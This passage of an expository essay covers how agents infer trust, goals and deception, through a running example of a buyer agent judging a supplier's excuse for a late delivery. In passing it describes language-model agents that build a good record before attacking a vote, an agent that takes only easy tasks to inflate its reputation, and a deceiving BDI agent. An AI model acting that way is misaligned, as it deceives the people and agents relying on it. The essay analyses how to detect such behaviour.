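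Each further split, by product or by season, leaves fewer of the eleven orders in each category, and every new category starts at 0.5. The buyer must also have thought of the right category. *$\Sigma$-Mem* (2026) notes that the best-known trust models of the early 2000s kept their statistics over categories defined in advance. A buyer that chooses categories by asking what a disloyal supplier would want has begun to infer goals as well as count outcomes.

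### Newcomers, new names and high stakes

A newcomer and a supplier with five good orders and five bad ones both score 0.5. Confidence distinguishes them, but the buyer still doesn't know what to expect of the newcomer. Teacy and colleagues suggest, as future work, starting from what the buyer knows of a newcomer's role and relationships instead of from a blank record.

A supplier can also use the starting score to escape a bad record. With two good orders and six bad ones, its score is 0.3, but registering under a new name returns it to 0.5. Jøsang and Ismail recognise the problem and assume that some form of authentication prevents it. A market could start newcomers lower, but then honest newcomers would be trusted less too. Re-registration is much of what Omicini had in mind when he doubted that reputation works in systems whose membership keeps changing. Public registries of agent reputation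 now exist, including one specified in the ERC-8004 standard, but *MiniRep* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the feedback in deployed registries rarely rests on interactions anyone can verify.

An agent can also behave well until it has more to gain by cheating. Jøsang and Ismail recount how three men tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for $135,805. Two of them had good ratings, partly from rating each other and partly from earlier honest sales. A forgetting factor doesn't help, because the record contains no bad conduct until the fraud. Jøsang and Ismail's system can instead weight each outcome by the value of the deal. If the supplier's ten earlier orders were small and each counted for a tenth of a large one, its score before the eleventh order would have been 1.8/3, or 0.60, instead of 0.75. *Intelligent AI Delegation* warns of a related trick, in which an agent accepts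 only easy, low-risk tasks to inflate its record. It proposes caps on transaction value and mandatory oversight for agents that have earned little trust, which limit what an agent can gain by cheating early.

Zhang and colleagues check an agent's current work as well as its record. In their setting, ten language-model agents answer the same question and a weighted vote picks the final answer. If three agents with excellent records agree on a wrong answer, they can outvote seven honest ones. The method therefore estimates the quality of each new answer before the vote and reduces an agent's weight if the answer looks poor, whatever its record. On competition mathematics, averaged over 112 combinations of attack type, choice of malicious agents and mix of models, this gave 61.95 per cent correct answers, against 54.37 per cent for the beta score, the best alternative. On programming tasks,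 they looked separately at agents that first built a reputation and then attacked. The method beat the best alternative in five of eight conditions and tied in two, with gains of one to three percentage points over alternatives that already solved about 80 per cent of the tasks.

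## Inferring beliefs and goals when behaviour departs from expectation

A buyer can also use inverse planning to calculate what the supplier probably wants. The buyer assumes that the supplier chooses actions that roughly serve its goals, given its beliefs, and works backwards from the actions to the goals and beliefs. This works even for an act the buyer has never seen before, as long as it can work out what kind of supplier would have a reason for it. The supplier's remark about the port is also evidence, but the buyer can learn a good deal from the supplier's conduct before considering the remark.

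### From actions to goals

Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, begin with a woman who is walking down a street, stops, and runs back the other way. She may be erratic, she may have changed her mind about where she is going, or she may have just posted a letter and be hurrying to her next errand. To compare such possibilities, an observer can use Bayes' rule:

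P(goal | actions, environment) ∝ P(actions | goal, environment) × P(goal | environment)

The prior is the probability that the agent has a particular goal, before the observer sees the agent act. The likelihood is the probability that an agent with that goal would act this way in these surroundings. The observer multiplies the two for each goal and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. This gives the posterior, the probability of each goal given what the agent did.

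The observer obtains the likelihood by planning on the other agent's behalf. For each possible goal, it calculates what every available action would be worth to an agent with that goal, after costs. It then assumes that the agent chooses each action with a probability proportional to

e^(β × value of the action)

where β measures how reliably the agent picks the best option. At β = 0 the agent acts at random, and as β grows it makes fewer mistakes. Some earlier methods instead estimated the likelihood from a large collection of past actions, which a buyer with eleven orders doesn't have.

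Baker and colleagues tested whether people reason like this. Sixteen volunteers watched a dot, representing an alien, move through a maze towards one of three marked goals. Some mazes had a wall with a gap in it. When the dot went around the wall instead of through the gap, people rated goal A nearly twice as likely as goal B, because the gap was the shorter way to B. The predictions of the best version of the model, which lets the agent occasionally change its goal, had a correlation of 0.97 with people's average ratings.

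A crude rule, that the dot's goal is whatever it last moved towards, reached 0.96 because most paths point clearly at one goal. The rule failed when the latest steps fitted A and B equally well, since it ignored the earlier detour that people took into account. These results show that the calculation resembles human judgement, but not that it would judge a supplier correctly.

### Two updates about the supplier

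The buyer began with probabilities of 50, 30 and 20 per cent for a blocked, a careless and a diverting supplier. Suppose it notices that the supplier paid for an express lorry to carry the late parts on the last leg. This makes most sense for a supplier that wants to serve this buyer quickly. The buyer estimates that a blocked supplier would do this with probability 0.6, a careless one with 0.5 and a diverting one with 0.25. Multiplying these by the starting probabilities and rescaling the results to total 100 per cent gives 60, 30 and 10 per cent.

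Then the buyer discovers that, on the day its order was due, the supplier was offering the same goods on another market. A blocked supplier has little reason to do this, because its stock is stuck and already promised. A careless supplier might have stock but isn't looking for another customer. The buyer gives the offer a probability of 0.1 in each of these cases instead of zero, since a program may have posted it automatically. If the supplier is looking for a higher bidder, the offer is an obvious step, and the buyer gives it a probability of 0.7.

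| Cause | Before | Probability of the offer | Product | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.375 |
| Careless | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.03 | 0.1875 |
| Diverted | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.07 | 0.4375 |

Diversion is now the most probable cause, but its probability is still below one half. A blocked supplier is still twice as likely as a careless one, because the offer was equally improbable for both.

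The result depends heavily on β. The likelihoods in the table correspond to β = 1 if a diverting supplier values making the offer about 0.85 more than holding back, and the other two value it about 2.2 less. If the buyer keeps those values but assumes the supplier plans more reliably, with β = 2, the probability of diversion rises to about 89 per cent. With β = 0.5 it is only 21 per cent, because a supplier that often acts against its own interests might have made the offer for no good reason. The buyer therefore needs some idea of how competent the supplier is before it can infer much about what the supplier wants.

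### How surprised the buyer should be

The buyer's expectation is what its current model predicts the supplier will do. Baker and colleagues calculate it by averaging over the possible goals:

P(next action | past actions) = sum over goals of P(next action | goal) × P(goal | past actions)

Both terms on the right also depend on the environment. For the offer on the other market, the equation gives 0.06 + 0.03 + 0.07 = 0.16, so the buyer had expected such an offer with a probability of 16 per cent. A lower figure would mean a worse mismatch between the model and the supplier's behaviour. After the update, the same calculation gives 0.36 for a similar offer around the next due date, if the supplier's goals stay the same. A second offer would therefore surprise the buyer less than the first, but it would still raise the probability of diversion to about 84 per cent.

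The buyer should change its estimates of the causes only if the act was more probable under some causes than others. A low probability alone isn't enough, because any act is improbable when described in enough detail, such as an offer of exactly 43 parts at 10.17 in the morning. Suppose the supplier unexpectedly refunds the whole order, and the buyer had given this a probability of 0.01 under all three causes. Bayes' rule then leaves the estimates unchanged. But if acts like this keep happening, the buyer should suspect that the true cause isn't on its list, such as the supplier closing its business.

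The buyer must also decide whether an old estimate was wrong or the supplier has changed. Baker and colleagues include a parameter for the probability that the agent switches goals after any given action. When this probability is zero, the observer weighs all past actions as evidence about a single goal. Near one, only the latest actions count. In between, the observer gives up its old conclusion only when the new behaviour contradicts it strongly enough. This improves on the forgetting factor in a reputation score, which discounts old orders at the same rate whether or not anything has changed.

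People seem to allow for changed goals. In a second experiment, volunteers saw a whole path and then judged what the alien had wanted at an earlier point. Their answers had a correlation of 0.95 with the model with changing goals. The correlation was 0.57 for a version with one fixed goal, because that version gives the same answer for every point on the path.

### Mistaken beliefs

The 2009 model assumes that the agent knows its surroundings, so it can't represent a supplier that acts on false information. *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) removes this assumption. In its example, a hungry student leaves his office and sees a Korean food truck. He walks past it and around a building, finds a Lebanese truck in the only other parking space, and goes back to the Korean one. People conclude that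 he most wanted Mexican food and expected to find the Mexican truck behind the building, although no Mexican truck appears in the scene.

To draw this conclusion, the observer has to infer beliefs and desires together. The formula multiplies four terms:

P(action | beliefs, desires) × P(beliefs | percepts, earlier beliefs) × P(percepts | situation) × P(earlier beliefs, desires, situation)

From right to left, the factors are the prior, what the agent could see from its position, how it should have revised its beliefs in response, and what it would then do to get what it wants. Their product is proportional to the probability of that whole combination given the action.

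In 73 scenarios of this kind, the model's estimates correlated at 0.91 with people's judgements of the student's desires and at 0.78 with their judgements of his beliefs. For a version in which the student always knows the truth, the correlations were 0.72 for desires and almost zero for beliefs. A version in which the student does not mind walking did about as badly, since a detour is informative only if he would have preferred to avoid it. A rule based on the direction of movement, with ten weights fitted to the data, matched the full model on beliefs, but its correlation for desires was only 0.62.

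The analysis excluded five of the original 78 scenarios because no rational agent would have behaved as shown in them. That is reasonable in a study of how people interpret rational agents, but a buyer cannot exclude the cases in which its supplier acts irrationally.

An observer can use the same reasoning to learn about the world. In another experiment, people used a customer's path and known preferences to infer the locations of three food carts they couldn't see. The model's estimates had a correlation of 0.91 with theirs, compared with 0.61 for a rule based on movement. In the example of the two self-driving cars, Car B could infer from the braking alone that Car A had probably seen something on the crossing, and slow down before asking why.

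### Whether to revise beliefs, goals or competence

Suppose that the supplier sends the twelfth order to the port while the port is still closed. The buyer had expected it to use another route. There are several ways to account for the mistake:

- The supplier may not have known about the closure. The buyer should then revise its estimate of the supplier's beliefs, and expect it to change the route as soon as it finds out.
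- The supplier may have known and had something to gain, for instance if its contract lets it charge for storage. The buyer should then revise its estimate of the supplier's goals, and expect the same again wherever such a charge is possible.
- The supplier may have known and had nothing to gain. The buyer should then think less of its competence, and expect errors elsewhere too, including some that cost the supplier money.

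The buyer can use Bayes' rule to weigh all of these explanations at once, but usually needs further facts to tell them apart. For the first, the buyer can check whether the harbour authority had announced the closure before the ship left. For the second, it can check the terms of the contract. For the third, it can look at tasks in which the supplier's interests aren't in doubt. If the supplier ships to closed ports but never makes a mistake in its own invoices, it is probably not careless in general.

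An agent's goals may also concern the other agent directly. *Help or Hinder* (Ullman, Baker and colleagues, 2009) uses inverse planning with several agents to model how people recognise that one agent is helping or hindering another, for example as it tries to climb a hill. A supplier that diverts the buyer's goods to another customer is indifferent to the buyer's success, but a saboteur wants the buyer to fail, so it might delay an order even when no other customer wants the goods.

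### When the supplier models the buyer

The supplier may expect the buyer to check the other market and sell the goods privately instead. If the buyer checks and finds no public offer, the likelihoods in the table imply that the probability of diversion should fall from 10 per cent to under 4 per cent. But if a diverting supplier that expects a check posts a public offer only one time in ten, the same rate as under the other two hypotheses, finding no offer leaves the probability at 10 per cent. To interpret the supplier's conduct correctly, the buyer therefore needs to model how the supplier models the buyer.

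Interactive POMDPs, introduced in 2005, provide a framework for inferring another agent's beliefs and goals. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, describes an agent that can't see the state of the world directly. The agent keeps a probability for each possible state, updates these probabilities with every observation, and chooses the action with the best expected result. An ordinary POMDP treats other agents only as random noise. *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* (Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi, 2011) illustrates the problem with a game in which one of two doors hides a prize and the other a tiger. The player can give up some reward to listen for growls. A player that treats a second player as noise has to give an earlier growl less weight, because the second player may have opened a door since. It also never learns the second player's habits, because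 the noise is a fixed part of its model of the world.

Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi therefore add models of the other agent to the states that the first agent is uncertain about. In the level-by-level form set out in *Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs* (2014), the states for agent i at level l are

IS(i, l) = S × M(j, l − 1), with IS(i, 0) = S

where S is the set of physical states and M(j, l − 1) is the set of possible models of agent j, one level down. A buyer at level 0 thinks only about ports, ships and stock. A buyer at level 1 also considers what a level-0 supplier might believe and want. At level 2 it considers a supplier that has its own ideas about the buyer. The food-truck model is a level-1 observer of a level-0 student, who doesn't know or care that anyone is watching.

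Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi call a model "intentional" if it attributes beliefs, preferences and rational choice to another agent, and "subintentional" if it doesn't. One of their subintentional models assumes that the agent acts according to fixed but unknown probabilities, which the observer estimates from experience. The beta reputation score is the two-outcome version of this model. A buyer can therefore keep a model based on the supplier's record alongside the intentional ones, and weight each model according to the evidence.

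Nesting greatly increases the computation required. If the buyer considers ten models of the supplier, and each of these contains ten models of the buyer, there are a hundred models at the second level and a thousand at the third. The buyer has to solve a planning problem for each model to predict what that agent would do, and must repeat much of the work when new evidence arrives. If the nesting has no limit, a program can get closer to the best plan but never finish computing it, so Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi stop the nesting at a finite level. They find that plans made with models of the other agent are at least as good as plans that treat that agent as noise, and usually better.

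*Interactive POMDP Lite* (2013) reduces the computation needed by predicting the other agent as if it could see the whole environment. At the lowest level of reasoning, the agent assumes the other acts at random, and at each higher level it assumes the other reasons at some lower level. A buyer using this method can't infer that the supplier is mistaken about the port, because the method assumes the supplier sees everything.

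How many levels deep the buyer should model the supplier depends on what the supplier does. A third level doesn't help with a supplier that never considers whether the buyer is watching. Researchers have since tested whether language-model agents make better decisions when they model one another, and the results are relevant to whether even the first level is worthwhile.

### Learned models and policy graphs

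Another approach is to learn how agents behave from examples instead of assuming that they plan rationally. ToMnet, a neural network that DeepMind researchers presented in 2018, is a well-known early case. It was trained on the movements of many simple agents in small grid worlds and learned to predict what a new agent would do, given a few examples of its behaviour. Cuzzolin lists several later networks, including one that combines video of a scene with each person's gaze and body language. But he describes Bayesian theory of mind as the mainstream approach to uncertainty.

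In *Policy Graphs and Intention*, Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues (2025) use a more transparent method based on counting. They build a graph of an agent's behaviour without access to its program. Each node is a simplified description of a situation, and the links record how often the agent took each action there and what happened next. The observer then proposes a desire, defined as performing a certain action in certain situations, such as handing over a finished soup at the serving counter. The agent's intention to fulfil that desire from a given situation is the probability that it will do so, calculated by adding up the probabilities of all the paths in the graph that lead from that situation to the desired action.

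The observer also sets a commitment threshold, the lowest probability at which it will say that the agent intends something. A lower threshold lets it explain more of the agent's behaviour, but more of those explanations will be wrong. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues measure both effects, so the observer can choose a balance between them. They also note that the observer need not be human.

The method was tested on pairs of agents in Overcooked, a game about cooking and serving onion soup, using graphs built from 1,500 recorded games. In one situation, an agent stood in front of a pot of finished soup with a dish in its hand, but its intention to serve was only 50.5 per cent. In the other 49.5 per cent of cases, it let its partner serve instead. According to the graph, this happened because the partner was standing near the dishes and often picked one up, after which it was stuck with the dish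 and stopped cooking.

In another kitchen, one agent spent 80 per cent of its time waiting for its partner to pass it onions. The method attributes little intention to an agent in this position because the agent can't make progress. Montese (2026), in *Explaining Agent Intentions*, identifies this as a general flaw, since the method's measure of intention mixes how much the agent wants something with how feasible it is. This would be a serious problem for the buyer. A supplier stuck behind a closed port and one that has sold the goods elsewhere are both unlikely to deliver on time, so both would appear to lack the intention to do so.

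Montese proposes comparing the intention with a "potential intention", the highest probability the agent could have achieved by always choosing the best action. Suppose both suppliers have a 10 per cent chance of delivering on time. If the blocked supplier could have raised this to only 12 per cent, it is doing nearly all it can, but if the diverting supplier could have reached 95 per cent, it isn't trying. This work is still in progress, and the comparison requires knowing what the supplier could have done, which policy graphs can't show for actions nobody has observed. A graph built from eleven orders would also be very sparse compared with one built from 1,500 games.

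### The same behaviour with opposite goals

Montese's comparison separates wanting from opportunity, but a supplier may also fall short of its potential because it plans badly. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove that an observer can't separate an agent's goals from its planning errors using behaviour alone. The paper is about machines that try to learn what humans want, but the mathematics applies to any observed agent.

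Armstrong and Mindermann divide the agent into a reward function R, which records how much it wants each outcome, and a planner p, which turns those wants into behaviour. The observer sees only the resulting policy, π = p(R), which specifies what the agent does in each situation. Any reward function is compatible with the observed policy, because there is always a planner that produces that policy regardless of the reward. Watching for longer doesn't help, since they already assume the observer knows the policy perfectly.

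A natural response is to prefer the simplest account. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward together. The following accounts of the supplier then come out among the simplest:

- It wants nothing and follows a fixed routine.
- At every moment it wants to do exactly what it is doing.
- At every moment it wants to avoid doing exactly what it is doing, and it always fails.

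Each of these accounts is hardly longer than a description of the behaviour, while a realistic account has to describe particular goals and weaknesses. Any realistic account also has a counterpart of about the same length, in which the goals are reversed and the planner pursues the opposite of what it wants. For example, a supplier that competently seeks high prices behaves the same way as one that seeks low prices but gets everything backwards. Armstrong and Mindermann call these claims about length semi-formal because they assume a reasonable programming language, a notion that nobody has defined precisely.

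Inverse planning avoids the problem only by assuming that the agent is roughly rational and that its mistakes are random, so systematic mistakes can mislead it badly. Suppose a supplier that wants to be punctual books transport late one time in ten, and one that wants to be late does so nine times in ten. The buyer initially thinks the supplier is a thousand times more likely to want to be punctual. Each late booking multiplies the odds that it wants to be late by nine, so after four in a row the buyer thinks this is more than six times as likely as the alternative. But a supplier that wants to be punctual and misreads the same timetable every week would produce the same run of late bookings.

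Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the observer must add assumptions about the agent's goals or planning that it can't derive from observation. People evidently make such assumptions, since they often agree about when somebody is being irrational. A buyer can assume that a commercial supplier prefers more money to less, which rules out the perverse twin. It can also allow for habitual errors, so that four late bookings count for little more than one. Such assumptions are easier to defend for a supplier, whose business is to make money, than for a person with many conflicting wishes.

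The objection is less troubling if the buyer only wants a forecast. If the supplier books late every week, the buyer can expect it to do so next week, whatever the reason. The reason matters when the buyer has to choose a remedy or faces a new situation. The buyer could ask the supplier, but answering is also behaviour, and the buyer will need an assumption about why the supplier answers as it does.

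## Judging an explanation by the motives behind it

When the supplier answers "the port was closed", it could have said something else, such as "we booked the ship too late", or not replied at all. The buyer can treat this choice as it treated the express lorry and the offer on the other market, and ask how likely each kind of supplier would be to make it. But the supplier hired the lorry to move parts, which the buyer happened to notice, whereas it sends the answer to change what the buyer believes. The buyer therefore also has to ask what the supplier would gain from that change.

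### Competence and motives

Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010), in *Epistemic Vigilance*, start from a conflict of interest in human conversation. A listener wants true and relevant information, but a speaker wants to produce some effect in the listener, and a false message may do this best. Sperber and colleagues claim that people can still rely on each other's word because they have mental mechanisms for guarding against misinformation, which the paper calls epistemic vigilance.

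Vigilance in this sense is compatible with trust. People walk through a crowded street without fear of collision, partly because everyone watches where the others are going and pays more attention when somebody looks absent-minded or aggressive. Sperber and colleagues argue that a listener must already be paying attention to notice that something seems wrong. They are replying to some psychologists who hold that people believe what they hear by default and become critical only when they notice a problem. An artificial agent that checks only suspicious messages likewise needs some way of picking them out.

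A reliable informant must be competent, meaning they have genuine information, and benevolent, meaning they intend to share it. Both can vary with the topic and the audience. Sperber and colleagues give the example of a woman who is generally reliable about Japanese prints, but less so when she is selling one. Wu, Liu and Oktar (2025) use the term "motivational vigilance" for attention to the intentions and incentives behind a message, and have tested language models for it.

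Vigilance about motives requires more theory of mind than vigilance about competence. The buyer can suspect an error just by considering that the supplier's belief about the port may be false, but to suspect deception it has to consider that the supplier wants it to believe something the supplier doesn't believe. In interactive POMDPs, suspecting deception requires a level-2 buyer.

Sperber and colleagues cite research showing that people are bad at spotting lies from behaviour, even with training, and even when the liars are three years old. A buyer agent that receives four words of text has no behaviour to examine, but it can check whether the message is consistent with its other beliefs. If it remembers that another shipment passed through the same port that week, it has to lower its confidence in either the supplier or its own records. Even if it rejects the message, it has learned what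 the supplier wants it to believe.

### From literal to suspicious listeners

The usual mathematical treatment of a speaker's choice of words is the Rational Speech Act framework, which Frank and Goodman introduced in 2012. Oktar, Sumers and Griffiths (2024), in *A Rational Model of Vigilance in Motivated Communication*, describe it in three steps. For an utterance u and a state of the world w:

1. A literal listener takes the words at face value. It rules out every state in which u is false and keeps its prior probabilities for the rest.
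2. A speaker who knows w imagines this literal listener and chooses u with a probability proportional to e^(β × usefulness of u), where β again measures how reliably the speaker picks the best option.
3. A pragmatic listener imagines this speaker and works backwards, so that P(w | u) ∝ P(u | w) × P(w).

The last step is inverse planning with an utterance as the action. Oktar and colleagues illustrate it with a pet that may be a dog or an elephant. A dog owner does better to say "my pet barks" than "my pet is a mammal". Both are true, but the second leaves a literal listener undecided. Suppose these are the only two sentences available, β is 1, and usefulness is the logarithm of the probability that the literal listener gives to the right animal. A dog owner then says "mammal" one time in three and an elephant owner always does, so a pragmatic listener who hears "mammal" is 75 per cent sure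 the pet is an elephant.

This reasoning assumes that the speaker wants the listener to know the truth. *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect* (2021) points out that different assumptions about what the speaker finds useful lead the listener to different conclusions from the same words. *A Cognitively Grounded Bayesian Framework for Misinformation Susceptibility* (2026) therefore gives each speaker a type, such as honest or deceptive. Oktar and colleagues instead use a sliding scale. They suppose that the speaker wants the listener to take some action a, which is worth R_L(a) to the listener and R_S(a) to the speaker. The speaker then values the action at

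λ × R_L(a) + (1 − λ) × R_S(a)

where λ is the speaker's benevolence. At λ = 1 the speaker cares only about the listener, and at λ = 0 only about itself. The speaker chooses its words for the actions they would lead a naive listener to take, again with the exponential rule. The vigilant listener inverts this choice:

P(R_L | u) ∝ P(u | R_S, R_L, λ) × P(R_S) × P(R_L) × P(λ)

If the listener isn't sure of the speaker's motives, it adds up the results over all the values of R_S and λ it considers possible.

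### What advice is worth

Suppose the supplier advises the buyer to ship its next order with forwarder A instead of forwarder B. The buyer knows that one forwarder is better for it, and at first gives each an even chance of being that one. The better forwarder is worth 1 to the buyer and the other 0. Forwarder A may also pay the supplier a commission, which is worth 1 to the supplier. Let β be 4, and suppose a naive buyer always follows advice.

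A supplier with λ = 0.5 that stands to earn the commission values A at 1 and B at 0 if A is the better forwarder, and it recommends A with probability 0.98. If B is better, the commission from A and the buyer's benefit from B are both worth 0.5 to the supplier, so it recommends each with probability 0.5. After a recommendation of A, the buyer's confidence that A is better is 0.98 / (0.98 + 0.5), or 66 per cent. The table gives the same calculation for other suppliers.

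| Supplier's benevolence (λ) | Buyer's confidence in A, no commission | Buyer's confidence in A, with commission |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.2 | 69% | 52% |
| 0.5 | 88% | 66% |
| 0.8 | 96% | 92% |
| 1 | 98% | 98% |

The commission makes the supplier's advice less valuable because it gives the supplier another reason to offer it. This effect is largest in the middle rows. A fully benevolent supplier ignores the money, and a wholly selfish supplier's advice is useless even without a commission, because the supplier then doesn't care which forwarder the buyer picks.

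An incentive can also make advice more credible. If the supplier earns a bonus only when the buyer picks the better forwarder, even a supplier with λ = 0 gives advice worth 98 per cent. The buyer therefore needs to know what the supplier gets paid for as well as how much.

### Whether people reason this way

*Rational vigilance of intentions and incentives guides learning from advice* (2025) tests the model on people. In the first experiment, 626 adults judged recommendations for credit cards, houses or medicines. In the credit card version, a stranger, a neighbour, a close friend or a romantic partner recommended a card and stood to earn nothing, $10, $100 or $1,000 if the participant signed up. Participants also rated how much each adviser cared about them and how attractive each bonus was, and the model used these ratings as inputs.

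People believed the advice less as the bonus grew, but the drop was smaller for advisers they thought cared about them. Across the 16 combinations, the model's predictions correlated with the average answers at 0.94 to 0.99. A much simpler rule, which subtracts the size of the incentive from the adviser's benevolence, fitted the individual answers slightly better, though each explained about 32 per cent of their variation. The model was better at predicting how the effect of a bonus varied between advisers.

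The second experiment distinguished the model from the subtraction rule. Another 555 adults read versions in which adviser and listener gained together, for example by splitting the referral bonus equally. Larger bonuses now made people trust the advice more. The model's correlations with the average answers were 0.96 in all three settings, while the subtraction rule's were negative. A rule that added the incentive would have worked here but failed in the first experiment. The analysis excluded 83 people who hadn't understood that adviser and listener gained together, so the result describes people who understood the incentives. The scenarios were also imaginary, so the experiment couldn't show whether the vigilant participants chose better cards.

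### The supplier's explanation

An explanation isn't quite a recommendation, but here too the supplier wants the buyer to act, in this case by ordering again. The buyer starts with the probabilities it reached after seeing the offer on the other market. It now has to estimate how likely each kind of supplier is to say "the port was closed".

A blocked supplier would almost certainly give this explanation, since it is true and clears the supplier of blame, so the buyer assigns it a probability of 0.9. A diverting supplier would probably lose the customer by admitting the real cause, so the buyer assigns 0.9 here too. A careless supplier has less to hide. It may admit the late booking and offer a discount, or it may not have followed the shipment closely enough to know about the port, so the buyer assigns 0.3.

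| Cause | Before | Probability of saying "the port was closed" | Product | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 0.375 | 0.9 | 0.3375 | 0.43 |
| Careless | 0.1875 | 0.3 | 0.0563 | 0.07 |
| Diverted | 0.4375 | 0.9 | 0.3938 | 0.50 |

The explanation almost rules out carelessness. The odds of a blocked supplier against a diverting one stay at six to seven, because both would have given the same explanation. Since carelessness is now less likely, both of these causes become more likely, so the buyer thinks diversion more likely than it did before hearing an innocent explanation.

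The earlier method, which used a single figure for the supplier's honesty, gives quite different results. From the same starting point, the original honesty figure of 80 per cent would bring the buyer to 75 per cent for a blocked supplier and 17.5 per cent for a diverting one. The 50 per cent figure from the supplier's record of explanations would bring it to about 55 and 32 per cent. Neither honesty figure accounts for the diverting supplier's stronger motive to blame the port.

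A confession should carry more weight, but it also has motives behind it. Suppose the supplier had said "we booked too late", and the buyer thought a blocked supplier would say this with probability 0.01, a careless one with probability 0.4 and a diverting one with probability 0.1. The probability of carelessness would rise to 61 per cent, but that of diversion would still be 36 per cent, since a supplier with a serious fault to hide may admit a smaller one.

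A listener who knows the facts can also work out a speaker's goals from what it said. *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework* (2021) describes models in which a listener does this, or works out the facts when it already knows the goals. If the buyer later learns what happened to the parts, it can use the supplier's explanation to learn something about the supplier's honesty.

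### Programs that deceive and programs that judge informants

The 2019 deception model of Sarkadi, Panisson and colleagues describes the diverting supplier's side of this exchange. It gives a BDI agent a model of its target's mind and draws on two psychological theories of how people deceive. The deceiver looks for a statement that, combined with what the target already believes, will lead the target to a false conclusion. It can't be certain this will work, because its model of the target may be wrong and the target may not trust it. In this exchange, the buyer already believes that its parts travel through the port, so the supplier only needs to mention the closure for the buyer to draw the false conclusion itself.

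Vinanzi and colleagues (2019) studied the receiver, using a humanoid robot that learns which people to believe. They took the task from research on children. Someone hides a sticker in one of two places, and an informant points to one of them. Helpers point to the right place and trickers to the wrong one. The robot keeps a separate probabilistic model of each informant, based on earlier rounds, and uses it to decide whether to follow the advice. Its behaviour matched the results with children. When it meets someone new, it starts from its memories of earlier informants, so a robot that has met mostly trickers begins by distrusting strangers.

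With two hiding places, a consistent tricker is as useful as a helper, because the robot can look in the other place. The buyer, however, would still have to decide between carelessness and diversion even if it knew that the port explanation was false. The robot's trickers also mislead every time, whereas a supplier may be honest until it gets a better offer. To anticipate that change, the buyer has to know what the supplier wants.

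An informant can also speak without knowing the answer. ToM4AI's *Poster Sessions* (2026), the programme of an AAAI workshop on theory of mind, lists a formal model of how such uninformed reports affect trust. The model involves the implicit intention behind the report. Suppose the supplier's agent never looked into the delay and sends "the port was closed" as a stock reply. The buyer learns nothing about the delay from this reply, but if it finds out that the agent never checked, it learns that the agent will assert things it doesn't know. Sperber and colleagues count such indifference, along with malice, as a failure of benevolence.

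A stock reply will sometimes be right by luck, which is a problem for methods that look only at accuracy. Hunter gives formal rules under which an agent's trust in others changes with the accuracy of their reports, so a lucky guess counts as much as an informed report. *Belief Revision and Trust* (2014) models expertise as an agent's ability to tell certain situations apart, and leaves honesty and deception to later work. *Towards a Logical Analysis of Misleading and Trust Erosion* distinguishes 81 ways of misleading someone and concludes that a theory of how they erode trust should cover belief, desire, intention and causality. That is a lot for a buyer to represent, but the port example already involves all four. The supplier believes that the port closed, wants another order, intends the buyer to draw the wrong conclusion, and says something true about an event that didn't cause the delay.

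### Different assumptions about motives

Two buyers can see the same evidence and disagree about what it means. Suppose a trusting buyer starts with a 60 per cent probability that the supplier is blocked, 35 that it is careless and 5 that it is diverting, while a suspicious buyer starts with 40, 20 and 40. Both see the lorry, the offer on the other market and the explanation, and both use the same likelihoods as before. The trusting buyer ends with a 17 per cent probability of diversion and the suspicious one with 72. *Rational vigilance of intentions and incentives guides learning from advice* suggests something similar happens in politics, where partisans hear the same testimony but think informants on the other side are selfish.

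More evidence like the offer, which was seven times as likely from a diverting supplier as from a blocked one, will bring the buyers closer to agreement. But the supplier could repeat its explanation a hundred times without narrowing the gap in the two buyers' odds between those causes.

A better reply is that the buyer can base its assumptions about motives partly on evidence. Incentives are often easier to find out than intentions. The buyer can check the price on the other market and whether the contract allows the supplier to sell there. If the other market paid less than the buyer did, a supplier that wants money had little reason to divert the goods. Past conduct also helps, because a supplier that has turned down better offers has shown something about λ. The buyer will still need a starting assumption, for the reasons Armstrong and Mindermann gave, but it can choose one that another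 buyer could inspect and dispute.

### A supplier that anticipates the buyer

The calculation depends on the buyer's estimate of what a dishonest supplier would say, and a clever supplier will try to make that estimate wrong. If the buyer had thought a diverting supplier would blame the port with a probability of only 0.2, it would have put the probability that the supplier was blocked at 70 per cent instead of 43, and the probability that it was diverting at 18 per cent instead of 50.

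A supplier can mislead a buyer without lying. *A Computational Account of Epistemic Vigilance*, by Fang, Hawkins and colleagues, studies speakers who mislead by selecting which truths to tell, such as an investigator funded by a drug company who reports that some patients improved and omits that most didn't. Checking each statement won't reveal the deception, so the listener also has to consider what else the speaker could have said. Suppose a supplier says its goods were stuck at a port. If that were true, it could have said when they arrived there, so leaving out the date is weak evidence that they weren't there. But a supplier that expects this reasoning will give a date, and the buyer then has to question the date too.

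This regress is less damaging than it looks, because a buyer that expects imitation isn't fooled by it. The 0.9 for the diverting supplier already accounts for it saying what an honest supplier would say. The excuse therefore leaves the buyer's odds where the other evidence put them, instead of shifting them toward the explanation the supplier wanted to promote. A deceiver gains only when the buyer underestimates it. This does happen, since the buyer has to stop reasoning at some level and the supplier may go one further. Alon's *Theory-of-Mind in Partially Observed, Mixed-Motive Games* models this kind of manipulation and proposes a framework that combines theory of mind with game theory to deter more capable agents from deceiving. A buyer might attempt the same by announcing that any late delivery, whatever the excuse, will halve the next order. The buyer then doesn't need to out-think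 the supplier, but it will also punish some suppliers that really were blocked.

### Too much suspicion

A buyer that expects imitation everywhere can't learn anything from what suppliers say. Nothing a blocked supplier said could then clear it, and the buyer might drop a good supplier because a port had closed. Alon reports that agents with excessive theory of mind develop something like paranoia and read too much into the behaviour of others.

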